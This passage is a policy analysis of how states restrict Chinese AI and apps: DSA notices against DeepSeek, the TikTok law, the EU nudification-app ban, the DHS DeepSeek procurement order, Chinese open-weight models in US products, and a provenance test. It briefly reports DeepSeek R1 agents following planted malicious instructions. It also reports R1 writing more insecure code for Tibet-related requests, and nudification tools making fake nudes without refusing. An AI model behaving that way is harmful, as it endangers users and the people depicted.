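On June 27, Kamp notified Apple and Google that the DeepSeek app was illegal content. She did so under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which lets anyone report illegal content to a platform. heise's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* pointed out that regulators normally punish GDPR violations with fines and that a block would be new.

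A notice under Article 16 of the DSA obliges a platform to examine the claim carefully and reach a decision, but the platform may reject the claim. The pressure to remove the content comes from liability. A platform is generally not liable for illegal content it does not know about, and a notice can end that protection, but only if a careful platform could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination, as with a pirated film. To decide whether DeepSeek's handling of data was legal, Apple would have had to assess Chinese surveillance law.

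Kamp's legal argument is also open to dispute. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises an article by the law professor Theodore Christakis, who argues that a foreign company that collects data directly from Europeans does not "transfer" it under the definition in the EU privacy regulators' guidelines. But Kamp also objected that DeepSeek passed the data to Chinese processors, companies that handle data on its behalf, and the guidelines may well count that as a transfer.

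Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back* reported that by August 2025 Google had said it did not intend to remove the app, while Apple had not answered. The commissioner's annual report, the Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit's *Jahresbericht 2025*, confirms that Google refused and adds that Apple did too. At the end of 2025, Kamp planned to complain through the stores' internal complaint systems under Article 20 of the DSA. If that failed, she could take the dispute to an outside settlement body under Article 21, but its decision would not be binding, so a store could lose and still keep the app. In April 2026, heise's *State data protection officers report record complaints and data breaches* mentioned the last reported step, a joint examination of DeepSeek by several German privacy regulators.

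Christakis would instead use a binding order under Article 9 of the DSA, as a last resort against companies that have no base in the EU and will not cooperate. A store could challenge such an order in court but could not refuse it outright. Article 9 only regulates how these orders work, so the authority must get its power to issue one from another law. The GDPR mainly gives privacy regulators power over whoever processes the data, in this case DeepSeek. A state that wanted to use the stores against uncertified AI would need to write the power to issue these orders into its AI law.

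### The TikTok law and its hosting clause

Congress's TikTok law targeted app stores from the start. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which President Biden signed on April 24, 2024, gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok's American business. If it did not, the law barred anyone from distributing, maintaining or updating the app for users in the United States through an app store or by providing internet hosting. The law imposed no penalty on people who kept using the app. Lawmakers feared that the Chinese government could use TikTok to collect data on about 170 million Americans or influence what they watched.

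The hosting clause applies to services including cloud computing, file storage and domain name servers. It could therefore cut off TikTok's website and the copies of the app already on people's phones, neither of which is affected by removal from the app stores. TikTok was particularly exposed because it had moved American users' data to servers run by Oracle, an American company, to reassure officials in Washington. DeepSeek, which stores its users' data in China, would be less exposed.

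A store or hosting company that broke the law faced a penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user who had access to the app as a result. If a court counted all of TikTok's American users, the total would be:

$5,000 × 170 million = $850 billion

That is a theoretical maximum, because a store would not have been responsible for users who could have reached TikTok without it. But even a 1% chance of paying it has an expected cost of $8.5 billion, probably more than either store could earn from TikTok in a year.

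The law would be awkward to use against a chatbot. It covers TikTok and ByteDance's other apps, and it lets the president designate apps from other companies controlled by a foreign adversary. To be designated, those apps must have more than a million monthly users and let people view content that other users have posted. People mostly use DeepSeek to talk to the model. The government could argue that links to shared conversations meet the content requirement, but writing a new definition would be safer.

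### Fourteen hours offline, and a year without enforcement

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025, two days before the deadline. The Biden administration said it would leave enforcement to Donald Trump, who was about to take office. TikTok replied that its suppliers needed a firmer assurance, and it shut down its US service on the evening of January 18. Apple and Google removed TikTok and ByteDance's other apps from their stores. The next day Trump promised that no company would be punished for helping to keep TikTok running, and the service returned after about 14 hours.

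On January 20 Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. TikTok's hosting companies relied on the order, but Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores until February 13, after they had received written assurances from the attorney general. Relying on the order was risky because a president cannot repeal a law, and a later administration could have sued over violations up to five years old.

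Being out of the app stores for those few weeks did TikTok little harm. People who already had the app could keep using it, and from February 7 Android users could install it from TikTok's website. Cloudflare estimated early that month that traffic to TikTok was only about 10% lower than before the shutdown. A longer absence would have done more damage, as people replaced their phones and old versions stopped working. The effect of the hosting clause is harder to judge, because TikTok shut itself down before any hosting company had to decide whether to cut it off.

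Some users also responded to the threat of a ban by joining another Chinese app. In the week before the deadline, more than 700,000 people joined the social network RedNote in two days, according to a person close to the company quoted by Reuters. The law did not cover RedNote unless the president designated it. A ban on all of a country's apps would have covered both apps, which is one advantage certification would have over bans on named products.

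Trump extended the pause in April and June 2025 and twice more in September. The law allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced and the agreements for it were binding. Trump made no such certification and told the Justice Department not to enforce the law. The attorney general, Pam Bondi, wrote to the stores and hosting companies that the government was giving up its claims against them, and argued that Congress could not use the law to override the president's national security powers.

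A sale closed on January 22, 2026, a year after the deadline. A new joint venture took control of American users' data and of the algorithm that chooses their videos. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Emirati investor, each hold 15%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the law treats a company as foreign-controlled. It also kept the American advertising and shopping businesses, and it licenses its algorithm to the joint venture, which retrains it on American data. The law forbids the new owners to cooperate with ByteDance on operating the algorithm, so it is debatable whether the sale complies. But the law leaves that decision to the president, and Trump had approved the deal.

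India had much less trouble removing the same app. After a deadly clash on its border with China in June 2020, it banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps. TikTok had about 200 million users in India, more than in the United States, yet it left both stores and stopped working within days. India was still blocking it five years later. India gave orders to the same two stores as the United States, and also to its own internet companies. But the Indian government wanted TikTok gone, whereas Trump, who had tried to ban the app in 2020, came to believe that it had helped him with young voters.

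### The EU ban on "nudification" apps

The European Union now bans AI nudification apps for what they do, wherever they come from. These apps turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude or sexual images. The AI Omnibus added them to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, along with systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and the ban took effect on December 2, 2026. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that nobody may sell or use such a system in the EU, and that providers of other image tools must build in safeguards against this use. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

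On the same day, the Commission sent formal questions to Apple's App Store, Google Play, Google Search and Meta. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, app stores are often the main way people get these apps. The Commission asked whether the services had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and how they stopped users, including children, from downloading illegal apps.

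It did not order Apple or Google to remove anything. But the DSA requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks of this kind, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover if they don't. The two stores therefore have more reason to satisfy the Commission than they had to satisfy Kamp. An app that advertises fake nudes is also much easier to recognise than one that breaks the rules on data transfers.

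Websites are a bigger problem. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most visited nudification sites still opened in Germany and Italy on the first morning of the ban. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Mantzarlis and a co-author tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a person. None rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free.

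One morning is too short to judge a ban, and Apple and Google cannot take a website down by removing an app. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), the only site that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law, which may mean that its operator had more to fear from European regulators than the others did. Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban, according to the Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026), whose members of the European Parliament had campaigned for it.

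At least two of the sites sent users' photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. If the label was correct, Alibaba may have no way to stop the sites from using it. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) argues that the EU's strongest rules apply only to the largest platforms, while most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites. It recommends that app stores, payment companies, hosting companies and domain registrars all have a duty to check whom they serve.

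### Making a store obey

Asking the developer to withdraw is the easiest method, and it worked in South Korea because DeepSeek wanted to return and could make the changes. A developer from an uncertified country could not regain access by making changes, so the importing state would soon have to deal with the app stores.

When a regulator notifies an app store that an app is illegal, the store still decides whether to remove it, and it has good reasons to refuse. If Apple had removed DeepSeek because one German regulator considered it illegal, any regulator in Europe could have asked it to remove other apps on the same basis, and Apple would have had to judge each claim. A certification scheme could publish a list of uncertified countries so that stores don't have to make these judgments, but the law would still have to require stores to follow the list.

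Penalties as large as those in the TikTok law can make a store remove an app it would like to keep, but only if officials are willing to impose them. Strong enforcement requires writing a ban into national law, but this does not guarantee that officials will apply it. The United States passed such a law for TikTok in 2024, then left it unenforced throughout 2025. Under a certification scheme, the international body would have had to respond by withdrawing its most powerful member's certificate over an app that more than 100 million of that member's residents used.

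A state could make a ban harder to suspend by letting private parties enforce it in court. Individuals and organisations can go directly to court under the EU's nudification ban, according to the European Commission, so a reluctant regulator cannot stop every case. If an AI law gave competitors or consumer groups the same right, an app store could not rely on a government letter promising not to enforce the ban. The government would also lose some freedom to trade the ban away in negotiations, which many governments would dislike.

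The stores would also need to know which apps to remove. DeepSeek and TikTok are well known, but thousands of other apps send users' questions to another company's model, and Apple's reviewers cannot see which model an app uses. Since November 2025, Apple has required developers to tell users when an app shares personal data with an outside AI service. A state could go further by applying China's display rule to store listings and requiring stores to remove apps that name the wrong model.

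Neither store could do much to stop people from using a general-purpose app to download uncertified open-weight models and run them on their phones. DeepSeek V4 is far too large to run on a phone, but smaller Chinese models can run on one. A state could order the stores to remove such apps, but people also use them to run models from certified countries.

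## The American ban on DeepSeek in federal procurement

A government can stop buying a product without having power over app stores or banks. On July 24, 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and to remove its products from their systems. Private companies and individuals may still use those products (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). But the order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", and an American software seller may not be able to tell whether that includes its own.

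### From Kaspersky to DeepSeek

In September 2017 DHS ordered civilian agencies to remove software made by Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company whose American sales the Commerce Department banned in 2024. Agencies had 30 days to find the software on their systems, 60 days to plan its removal and 90 days to begin removing it. Most had little to do, since only about 15% had found any, according to what a DHS official told Congress that November.

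The directive did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. Congress closed that gap in December 2017 with a law that banned products Kaspersky had developed "in whole or in part". A year later it passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. According to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*, the act grew out of the Kaspersky directive and gave the government a regular procedure for such bans.

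The government did not publish its first order under the Act until September 2025. It concerned Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, and covered intelligence agencies and the systems that hold the most sensitive intelligence. The order had been in effect since July 11, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025), and has no end date. The public entry, reproduced in Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain*, gives no reasons beyond a reference to information that the government had sent to Acronis, so other companies could not tell what would put them on the list.

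Bans on DeepSeek began with government devices. In early 2025 the Commerce Department and the Navy restricted it (Farrell 2026, *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*), as did the governors of Texas, New York and Virginia. The Virginia governor's *EO 46* required state employees and contractors to delete DeepSeek's apps from government devices by February 12, and barred everyone from using them over the state's wireless networks. Australia, Taiwan and South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers at about the same time.

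An administrator can enforce a ban like Virginia's fairly easily by blocking DeepSeek's app by name and its website by address. But the order covers only applications that DeepSeek developed, so an employee could still use the same model through an American company's website. A Senate bill is similarly limited to DeepSeek's app and any successor from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. Bills in Georgia and Kansas would also have kept other Chinese models off state devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

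In December 2025 the annual defence law restricted DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' national security systems. The administration was more cautious about action that would affect private business. *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that in June 2026 the government had still not put DeepSeek on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to listed foreign firms. DHS issued its procurement order about five weeks later.

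### Who recommends, who orders and who must search

The Act created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, whose members come from several agencies. Anyone inside or outside the government can refer a supplier to the council, which reviews public and secret information and makes a recommendation to the official responsible for the systems concerned. The supplier is notified and has 30 days to oppose the recommendation before the official decides whether to issue an order. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) lists three authorities that can issue orders: DHS for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for military ones, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. An exclusion order stops purchases, and a removal order makes agencies replace what they already have. The supplier can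 challenge either in a federal appeals court.

American suppliers can be excluded too. In 2026 the Defense Department removed Anthropic from its supply chain after a dispute over the company's limits on the use of Claude. President Trump had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Polsinelli's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* describes a six-month phase-out. A federal appeals court backed the Defense Department on a broad reading of the Act, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. An AI certification scheme would need narrower wording to prevent a government from using it to punish a supplier over a disagreement unrelated to the regulator in the supplier's country.

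A standard contract clause, FAR 52.204-30, bars contractors from supplying a banned product to the government or using one in performing the contract, as PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains. Contractors must also check SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders at least every three months. A contractor that finds a banned product must report it within three business days, then report what it has done about it within another ten business days. It must also pass these duties on to its subcontractors.

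Before bidding, a contractor must make a "reasonable inquiry", which means looking for relevant information it already has. It does not have to commission an audit. The connected-vehicle rule requires more of carmakers, who must investigate their suppliers and keep documents to prove it.

Inside Government Contracts noted that the Acronis ban applied to new contracts, and to existing ones once the parties modified them. Lawyers disagree about what counts as using a product, and National Law Review warned after the Acronis order that contractors could only speculate until regulators clarified the clause. If a contractor's bookkeeper asks DeepSeek to tidy up an invoice for a federal agency, the contractor may have broken the clause even though the agency never receives any AI product.

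### What DHS ordered

The order, Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, applies to civilian agencies in the executive branch. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), it leaves out their national security systems and the systems that hold the most closely guarded intelligence. Although secrets are most at risk in these systems, other officials handle the intelligence and defence agencies under the Act, and the December law already covered some of those systems.

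Agencies must keep DeepSeek and its affiliates off their approved product lists and online marketplaces. They must also immediately remove DeepSeek's products, and third-party products built on its "implementations", or seek an exception. Both Bot Mutiny and Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*, mention third-party products when describing the removal requirement but not the purchasing ban. On a strict reading, an agency could buy such a product but would then have to remove it, so cautious purchasing officers will probably not buy one.

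To get an exception, an agency must apply in writing within 60 days of the order, give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical function, and describe any other protections it could use. The cybersecurity agency CISA decides whether to grant the exception. If the 60 days ran from July 24, they ended on September 22, but DHS did not file the notice for publication until October 19, according to *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (EconoTimes, 2026). *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) also dates the disclosure to October. Agencies presumably received the order in July, but a supplier that first read about it in October may have been too late to ask its customer to apply.

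Until agencies have finished the removal, DHS encourages them to monitor their network traffic and add controls against data leaks. Monitoring can detect an employee's connection to DeepSeek's servers in China, but not the use of V4 hosted by an American cloud company, because that traffic looks the same as an agency's other traffic to that company.

Most of the department's reasons also concern DeepSeek's own service. DHS says that the company's servers are in China, that Chinese law gives the authorities broad access to private companies' systems, and that DeepSeek collects personal data and may track users. It adds that outside researchers found critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone app. These concerns don't apply to a copy of the weights running on an American server that sends nothing to China.

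One reason does apply to such a copy, because DHS says the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Ordinary malware is unlikely, since the file format that most developers now use for weights holds only data and cannot run code by itself. Vulnerabilities are a more serious concern. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government testing body, found that agents built on one of DeepSeek's R1 models were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. That is a good reason to keep such a model away from a government mailbox, although the tested model is older than V4 and the weakness may have nothing to do with China.

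### What counts as "developed using" DeepSeek

"Implementation" has no settled meaning for an AI model. It could mean DeepSeek's own chatbot and API, a copy of its weights that another company runs, or any software that uses either. DHS refers to "DeepSeek-hosted instances" when it discusses data collection, which suggests that "implementation" also includes copies hosted by others.

On that reading, the order covers a model that an American company fine-tuned from V4's weights and runs on American servers. The product still contains DeepSeek's work and any weaknesses that fine-tuning did not remove. The order therefore goes further than the 2017 directive, which did not cover Kaspersky code in other companies' products.

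A contractor that did the fine-tuning knows which model it started from. One that bought the finished model may find a clue in the licence file, because DeepSeek's MIT licence requires anyone who passes on a copy to include the original copyright notice. But a supplier that sells only access to a model on its own servers does not pass on a copy, so its customers may never see the notice. They would have to ask which model the product is based on, and the reasonable inquiry does not clearly require them to. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls third-party products a major tracking challenge.

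Suppose a programmer at a contractor uses DeepSeek to write part of a payroll program. In ordinary English, this is the clearest example of a product "developed using" DeepSeek. But the finished program contains no model and sends nothing to DeepSeek, so an agency would gain little by removing it unless the code was bad.

DeepSeek's models could write insecure code. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in November 2025 that R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time in a baseline test and 27% of the time when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suspected that this was an accidental effect of political training rather than deliberate sabotage. Either way, an agency could deal with the problem by checking the code, which it should do whoever wrote it.

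A ban on such code would also be nearly impossible to follow. A contractor can control which coding tools its own staff use, but a typical program includes hundreds of open-source components written by strangers. The code does not reliably show which AI assistant those strangers used. DHS probably did not mean to cover this case. If it did, few software companies could honestly promise that they complied.

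Distilled models are harder to classify. DeepSeek trained several small Llama and Qwen models on R1's answers and published them in January 2025. Those are DeepSeek products, so the order covers them even though Meta and Alibaba developed the original weights. But if an American company trains its own model on DeepSeek's answers, the result contains none of DeepSeek's weights. It may reproduce some of DeepSeek's behavior, but it is not obvious that it shares any hidden flaw.

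Nvidia's Nemotron models are an awkward case for the order, as Brand and Lambert noted when DHS published it. Nvidia describes much of its training data publicly, so a contractor can check whether it includes DeepSeek's answers. When a developer publishes less, the contractor has to rely on what the developer tells them.

The department's reasons apply most strongly to the fine-tuned model and least to the payroll program. But the False Claims Act gives contractors cause to be more cautious than those reasons warrant. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's losses, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A contractor's lawyers might therefore tell it to drop Nemotron even if DHS would never have objected.

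DHS could remove most of this uncertainty by defining its phrase, for example as any product that contains DeepSeek's weights or weights derived from them. Agencies could then require sellers to name the models in their products. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, could add this requirement to its AI contract terms. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the agency had introduced these terms and that its buyers could use them immediately.

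Even with a clear definition, the order would apply to only one developer. An agency that removed DeepSeek could switch to a model from Moonshot or Alibaba without violating the order, though the September advisory on distillation had accused all three companies. The Act deals with suppliers case by case, and each case needs a recommendation, a notice and an order. A contract clause that excluded models from every uncertified country would prevent such a switch, just as a ban on all Chinese apps would have covered both TikTok and RedNote.

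### Why start with procurement

A government buyer can refuse to buy, which gives it several advantages over a regulator. It doesn't need to find DeepSeek's assets, as the European regulators that fined Clearview would have had to do with Clearview's to collect, or persuade Apple that an app is illegal. It can also demand information that a seller would refuse to publish, because a seller that objects can look for another customer. Courts tend to give governments more freedom over their own computers than over other people's, and Kaspersky lost its suit over the federal ban on its software in 2018.

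Trade law is also less of an obstacle. The main WTO agreements on goods and services largely exempt what governments buy for their own use. A separate procurement agreement protects suppliers only if their country has joined it, and China has not. The United States could therefore exclude Chinese AI from federal contracts without having to show that the ban was necessary, as it had to for offshore gambling. It would need a better defence to exclude suppliers from Japan or the European Union, which have joined.

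The direct cost of giving up DeepSeek is probably small. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of their chatbots for $1, so agencies had little financial reason to choose a Chinese one. Searching for DeepSeek costs more, because every contractor that sells software has to find out what its products contain, including the many that have never used DeepSeek. An unclear phrase makes that search longer.

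The ban also puts little pressure on DeepSeek. The company gives its models away, so an agency that ran a free copy paid it nothing. The federal government spends roughly $750 billion a year on contracts, but a small part goes to AI, and DeepSeek was never likely to win much of it. China's government has even less reason to respond by changing its laws, particularly since DHS did not say what change would be enough.

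When reporters asked about the order, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of "overstretching" national security and of politicising trade and technology. She promised to protect Chinese companies but, in Chan's account, announced no countermeasure. DeepSeek did not immediately comment. China had proposed limits on exports of some advanced AI models a week earlier, before DHS made the order public, so the proposal is poor evidence of retaliation.

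China has used similar bans. In May 2023 its internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American memory chip maker. The regulator cited security risks, but many observers saw the ban as a response to American chip controls. The Chinese government buys from some of the largest American technology companies, so the United States could lose more from an exchange of procurement bans than DeepSeek would lose from the American ban.

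### Do private buyers follow?

A procurement ban would matter much more if private companies copied it. The DeepSeek order has been public for less than seven weeks, so it is too early to tell whether they will, but older bans give some indication.

Kaspersky's sales in North America fell by 8% in 2017 and by another 25% in 2018, while its worldwide revenue grew. The federal ban probably contributed to the decline. But newspapers had been reporting for months that Russian intelligence might be using the software, and the retailer Best Buy stopped selling it a few days before DHS issued its directive. Those reports may have prompted both the government and private customers to act. In 2024, enough Americans still used Kaspersky that the Commerce Department thought a sales ban worthwhile.

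TikTok, by contrast, gained American users after Congress banned it from federal devices in December 2022. A 2023 rule extended the ban to devices that contractors use for government work. TikTok reported 150 million American users in March 2023 and 170 million early the next year. A government warning gives antivirus customers a direct reason to leave, because they choose the software they trust to protect them, but people who use TikTok for entertainment are unlikely to care whether federal agencies allow it on government phones.

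A company choosing an AI model falls somewhere between the two. A bank may worry about DeepSeek for much the same reasons as DHS, while a start-up that runs the weights on its own servers can reasonably decide that most of those reasons don't apply. The device bans of early 2025 did not stop American firms from adopting Chinese open-weight models, as shown by a 2026 letter in which 179 AI companies asked the government not to restrict the models. The bans may have deterred other firms, but those firms would have had no reason to sign the letter.

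Companies that sell to both the government and private customers are the most likely to change. Maintaining a separate federal version of a product costs money, so a software company may remove DeepSeek from every version. A company that earns little from federal contracts could give them up instead.

Congress has already written a stronger rule for Chinese telecommunications equipment. Since August 2020, federal agencies have generally been barred from contracting with any company that uses Huawei or ZTE equipment in an important part of its systems, even if that equipment has nothing to do with the government's work. The same rule for DeepSeek would make a contractor choose between the model and its federal business. It would also be expensive to follow. The government estimated that contractors would spend more than $10 billion complying with the Huawei rule in the first year, and DeepSeek's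 model can be harder to find in a company's systems than a Huawei router, which has a label.

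## Chinese open-weight models inside American products

Federal agencies can stop buying from DeepSeek, but a private American company can still download Chinese weights, train them further and sell the result under its own name. Downloaded weights are the hardest form of AI to shut out because there is no foreign server to block, no payment to stop and no limit on copies. American companies already use a lot of them.

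### How much American companies use Chinese models

Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one API. On July 7, 2026, CNBC reported that Chinese models had accounted for more than 30% of US companies' tokens there every week since February 8, with a peak of 46%, compared with 4.5% in the first half of 2025 (reproduced in Human Progress, *Chinese AI models are gaining ground with US companies*). The numbers come from OpenRouter's own data, according to Quartz (2026).

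Later reports put the share higher. Fortune (2026) gave 57% for one week in July. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cited estimates of about 60% from Bloomberg and 63% for the first week of July from the data firm GuruFocus. CNBC published its 46% peak that same week, so the analysts probably counted different customers as American companies.

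OpenRouter is also an unusual sample. Its customers are mostly cost-conscious independent developers and start-ups, as Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* points out. Counting tokens exaggerates the importance of cheap models, because companies give them the bulk work. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), the average request from an agent in October contained 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as a request from a person. Open-weight models from all countries handled 78% of tokens in the week of November 23, but closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending.

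Chinese models make up a much smaller share of company AI budgets. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, surveyed almost 400 people who manage AI spending at American companies. 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, says that Chinese models took 89% of the companies' spending on open models. But open models accounted for only 4% of their total model spending, so the Chinese share of that total was about 3.6%.

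*Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), by Ramp, which issues company payment cards, reports that in June 5.8% of Ramp's customers that spent money on AI paid for platforms that serve open-weight and Chinese models. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) puts the July figure at 6.1%. Of the June group, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Ramp's data exclude companies that download a model for free and companies that buy an American product without knowing it contains a Chinese model.

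Chinese models account for 41.4% of downloads of generative models on Hugging Face, five percentage points more than American ones, according to a news report quoted by DSHR (2026). Download counts don't show how many users a model has, because one company may download the same file every day while another downloads it once and runs it for years. Stanford researchers reported that 63% of new derivative models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on Chinese models, but most derivatives on the site are experiments that no company sells.

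American companies use Chinese open-weight models mainly because they are cheap. In July, Fortune put the price of a million output tokens at $50 for Anthropic's Fable and about $0.87 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with 25 employees, was spending more on Claude each month than on its payroll. In June it made DeepSeek V4 its default model. Lindy says the switch cut the cost of running its AI by about 95% and made answers slightly slower, but did not increase failures. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made two other Chinese models the default for its engineers and nearly halved its AI spending. A ban would take these savings away, although a cheap American open-weight model could restore some of them.

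### How Cursor's Chinese model came to light

Cursor, an American company, makes a popular tool for programmers. In March 2026 it launched its own coding model, Composer 2. Users soon spotted references to Kimi, a family of models from Moonshot AI in Beijing, and asked Cursor to explain. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

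Cursor was authorised to use Kimi. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated the company and said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, under a commercial partnership. But customers learned where the model came from because other users had noticed a name that Cursor left in place, and they might not have found out if Cursor had removed it.

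It is harder to decide whether Composer 2 is a Chinese model. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the finished model went into the Kimi base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. (The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, which is a different measure.) In May Cursor released Composer 2.5, built on the same base. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reports that Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the computing power behind that version.

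For Composer 2, Cursor's extra training used about three times as much computing power as the original training, and for Composer 2.5 nearly six times as much. Both models would therefore count as American under an origin rule with the European Commission's one-third threshold, but as Chinese under a rule worded like the one for car software, because Moonshot developed part of each. A regulator could not use either rule to determine whether a weakness in Kimi had survived Cursor's training.

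Cursor may not need Kimi for much longer. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company is training new models from scratch with hardware from SpaceX. Few companies that build on Chinese weights could afford to do the same.

### Model libraries, hosts and large customers

The United States could start by ordering Hugging Face to remove Chinese models, which the company would have to do because it is American. This would stop casual downloads but not the use of existing copies, and new users could turn to Chinese libraries such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

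Hugging Face would also struggle to find every derivative. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the site hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Hugging Face could recognise an exact copy by its hash, but not a fine-tuned version, and a derivative's page names the original only if the uploader chooses to include it.

Hosting companies are a better target, since most users of the largest models rent the hardware. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) found that some American users run Chinese models themselves, but many pay hosts such as Featherless and OpenRouter, partly to keep their data in the United States. A host that advertises a model such as Kimi knows it is serving a Chinese model. OpenRouter's marketplace had 131 suppliers of computing in 2026, up from 78 a year earlier, which is few enough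 for a regulator to contact all the American ones.

Some customers rent bare processors instead and load whatever model they like. The cloud company can see that the processors are busy, but normally doesn't know which model they are running. To find out, it would have to inspect its customers' files, and many would refuse.

Gomes suggests making platforms liable for hosting models without an attestation, a verifiable record of what is running and where. Public registries would record where models came from, and computing providers that failed to check their customers could be liable when those customers evaded export controls. Gomes proposes these measures as an alternative to restricting open weights, but an importing state could use them to enforce a ban. Attestation would work best if the chips produced the record, which older chips cannot do.

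A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would have gone further by banning imports of AI technology developed in China. Critics warned that it could make downloading DeepSeek a crime. Congress has not passed the bill.

Large businesses are the easiest users for a ban to reach. They have lawyers, auditors and competitors who might report them, and most of the heavy users in Ramp's data already have an account with OpenAI or Anthropic that they could switch back to. Some are cautious even without a ban, and Sinolytics describes companies that stress they run Chinese models only through American hosts. If the state required a signed declaration like the carmakers', a company in Cursor's position would have to disclose its use of Kimi or sign a false declaration.

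### How a provenance test works

A regulator that suspects a false declaration could test the model itself. A derivative usually continues a sentence much as its parent would, even after further training. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, used this similarity to build a test that needs only the suspect model's answers:

1. The tester collects a few thousand short prompts that break off where the next word is hard to guess. A famous quotation would be useless, because every model would complete it the same way.
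2. The tester gives the prompts to the suspect, to its possible parent and to several unrelated models of a similar kind, known as controls. For each prompt, the tester records the first token of every model's answer.
3. The tester calculates how often the suspect's token matched the parent's, and how often it matched each control's.
4. A statistical test checks whether the suspect matched the parent more often than it matched each control, by a wider margin than luck would explain. The suspect counts as a derivative only if the parent beats every control.

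Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the suspect matches the parent on 54% of 3,000 prompts and the closest control on 48%. The test divides the difference by its standard error, which measures how much such a difference would vary by luck:

z = (0.54 − 0.48) / √(2 × 0.51 × 0.49 / 3,000) ≈ 4.6

Luck alone would produce a gap that large about twice in a million tries, so the suspect clearly matches the parent more often than it matches this control. If the suspect had matched the parent on only 50% of prompts, z would be about 1.5. Luck would produce that gap about 6% of the time, which is above the test's 5% limit, so the test would not report a relationship. With several controls, the test also sets stricter limits for the other comparisons, since each one could produce a false positive.

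Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, it found 80–90% of the derivatives, and 90–95% of the relationships it reported were real. When the tester named a suspected parent in advance, nearly all were real. The controls have to be well chosen, because two unrelated models can resemble each other simply by sharing a specialty, such as medicine. With only four controls picked at random from a varied collection, fewer than 10% of the reported relationships were real.

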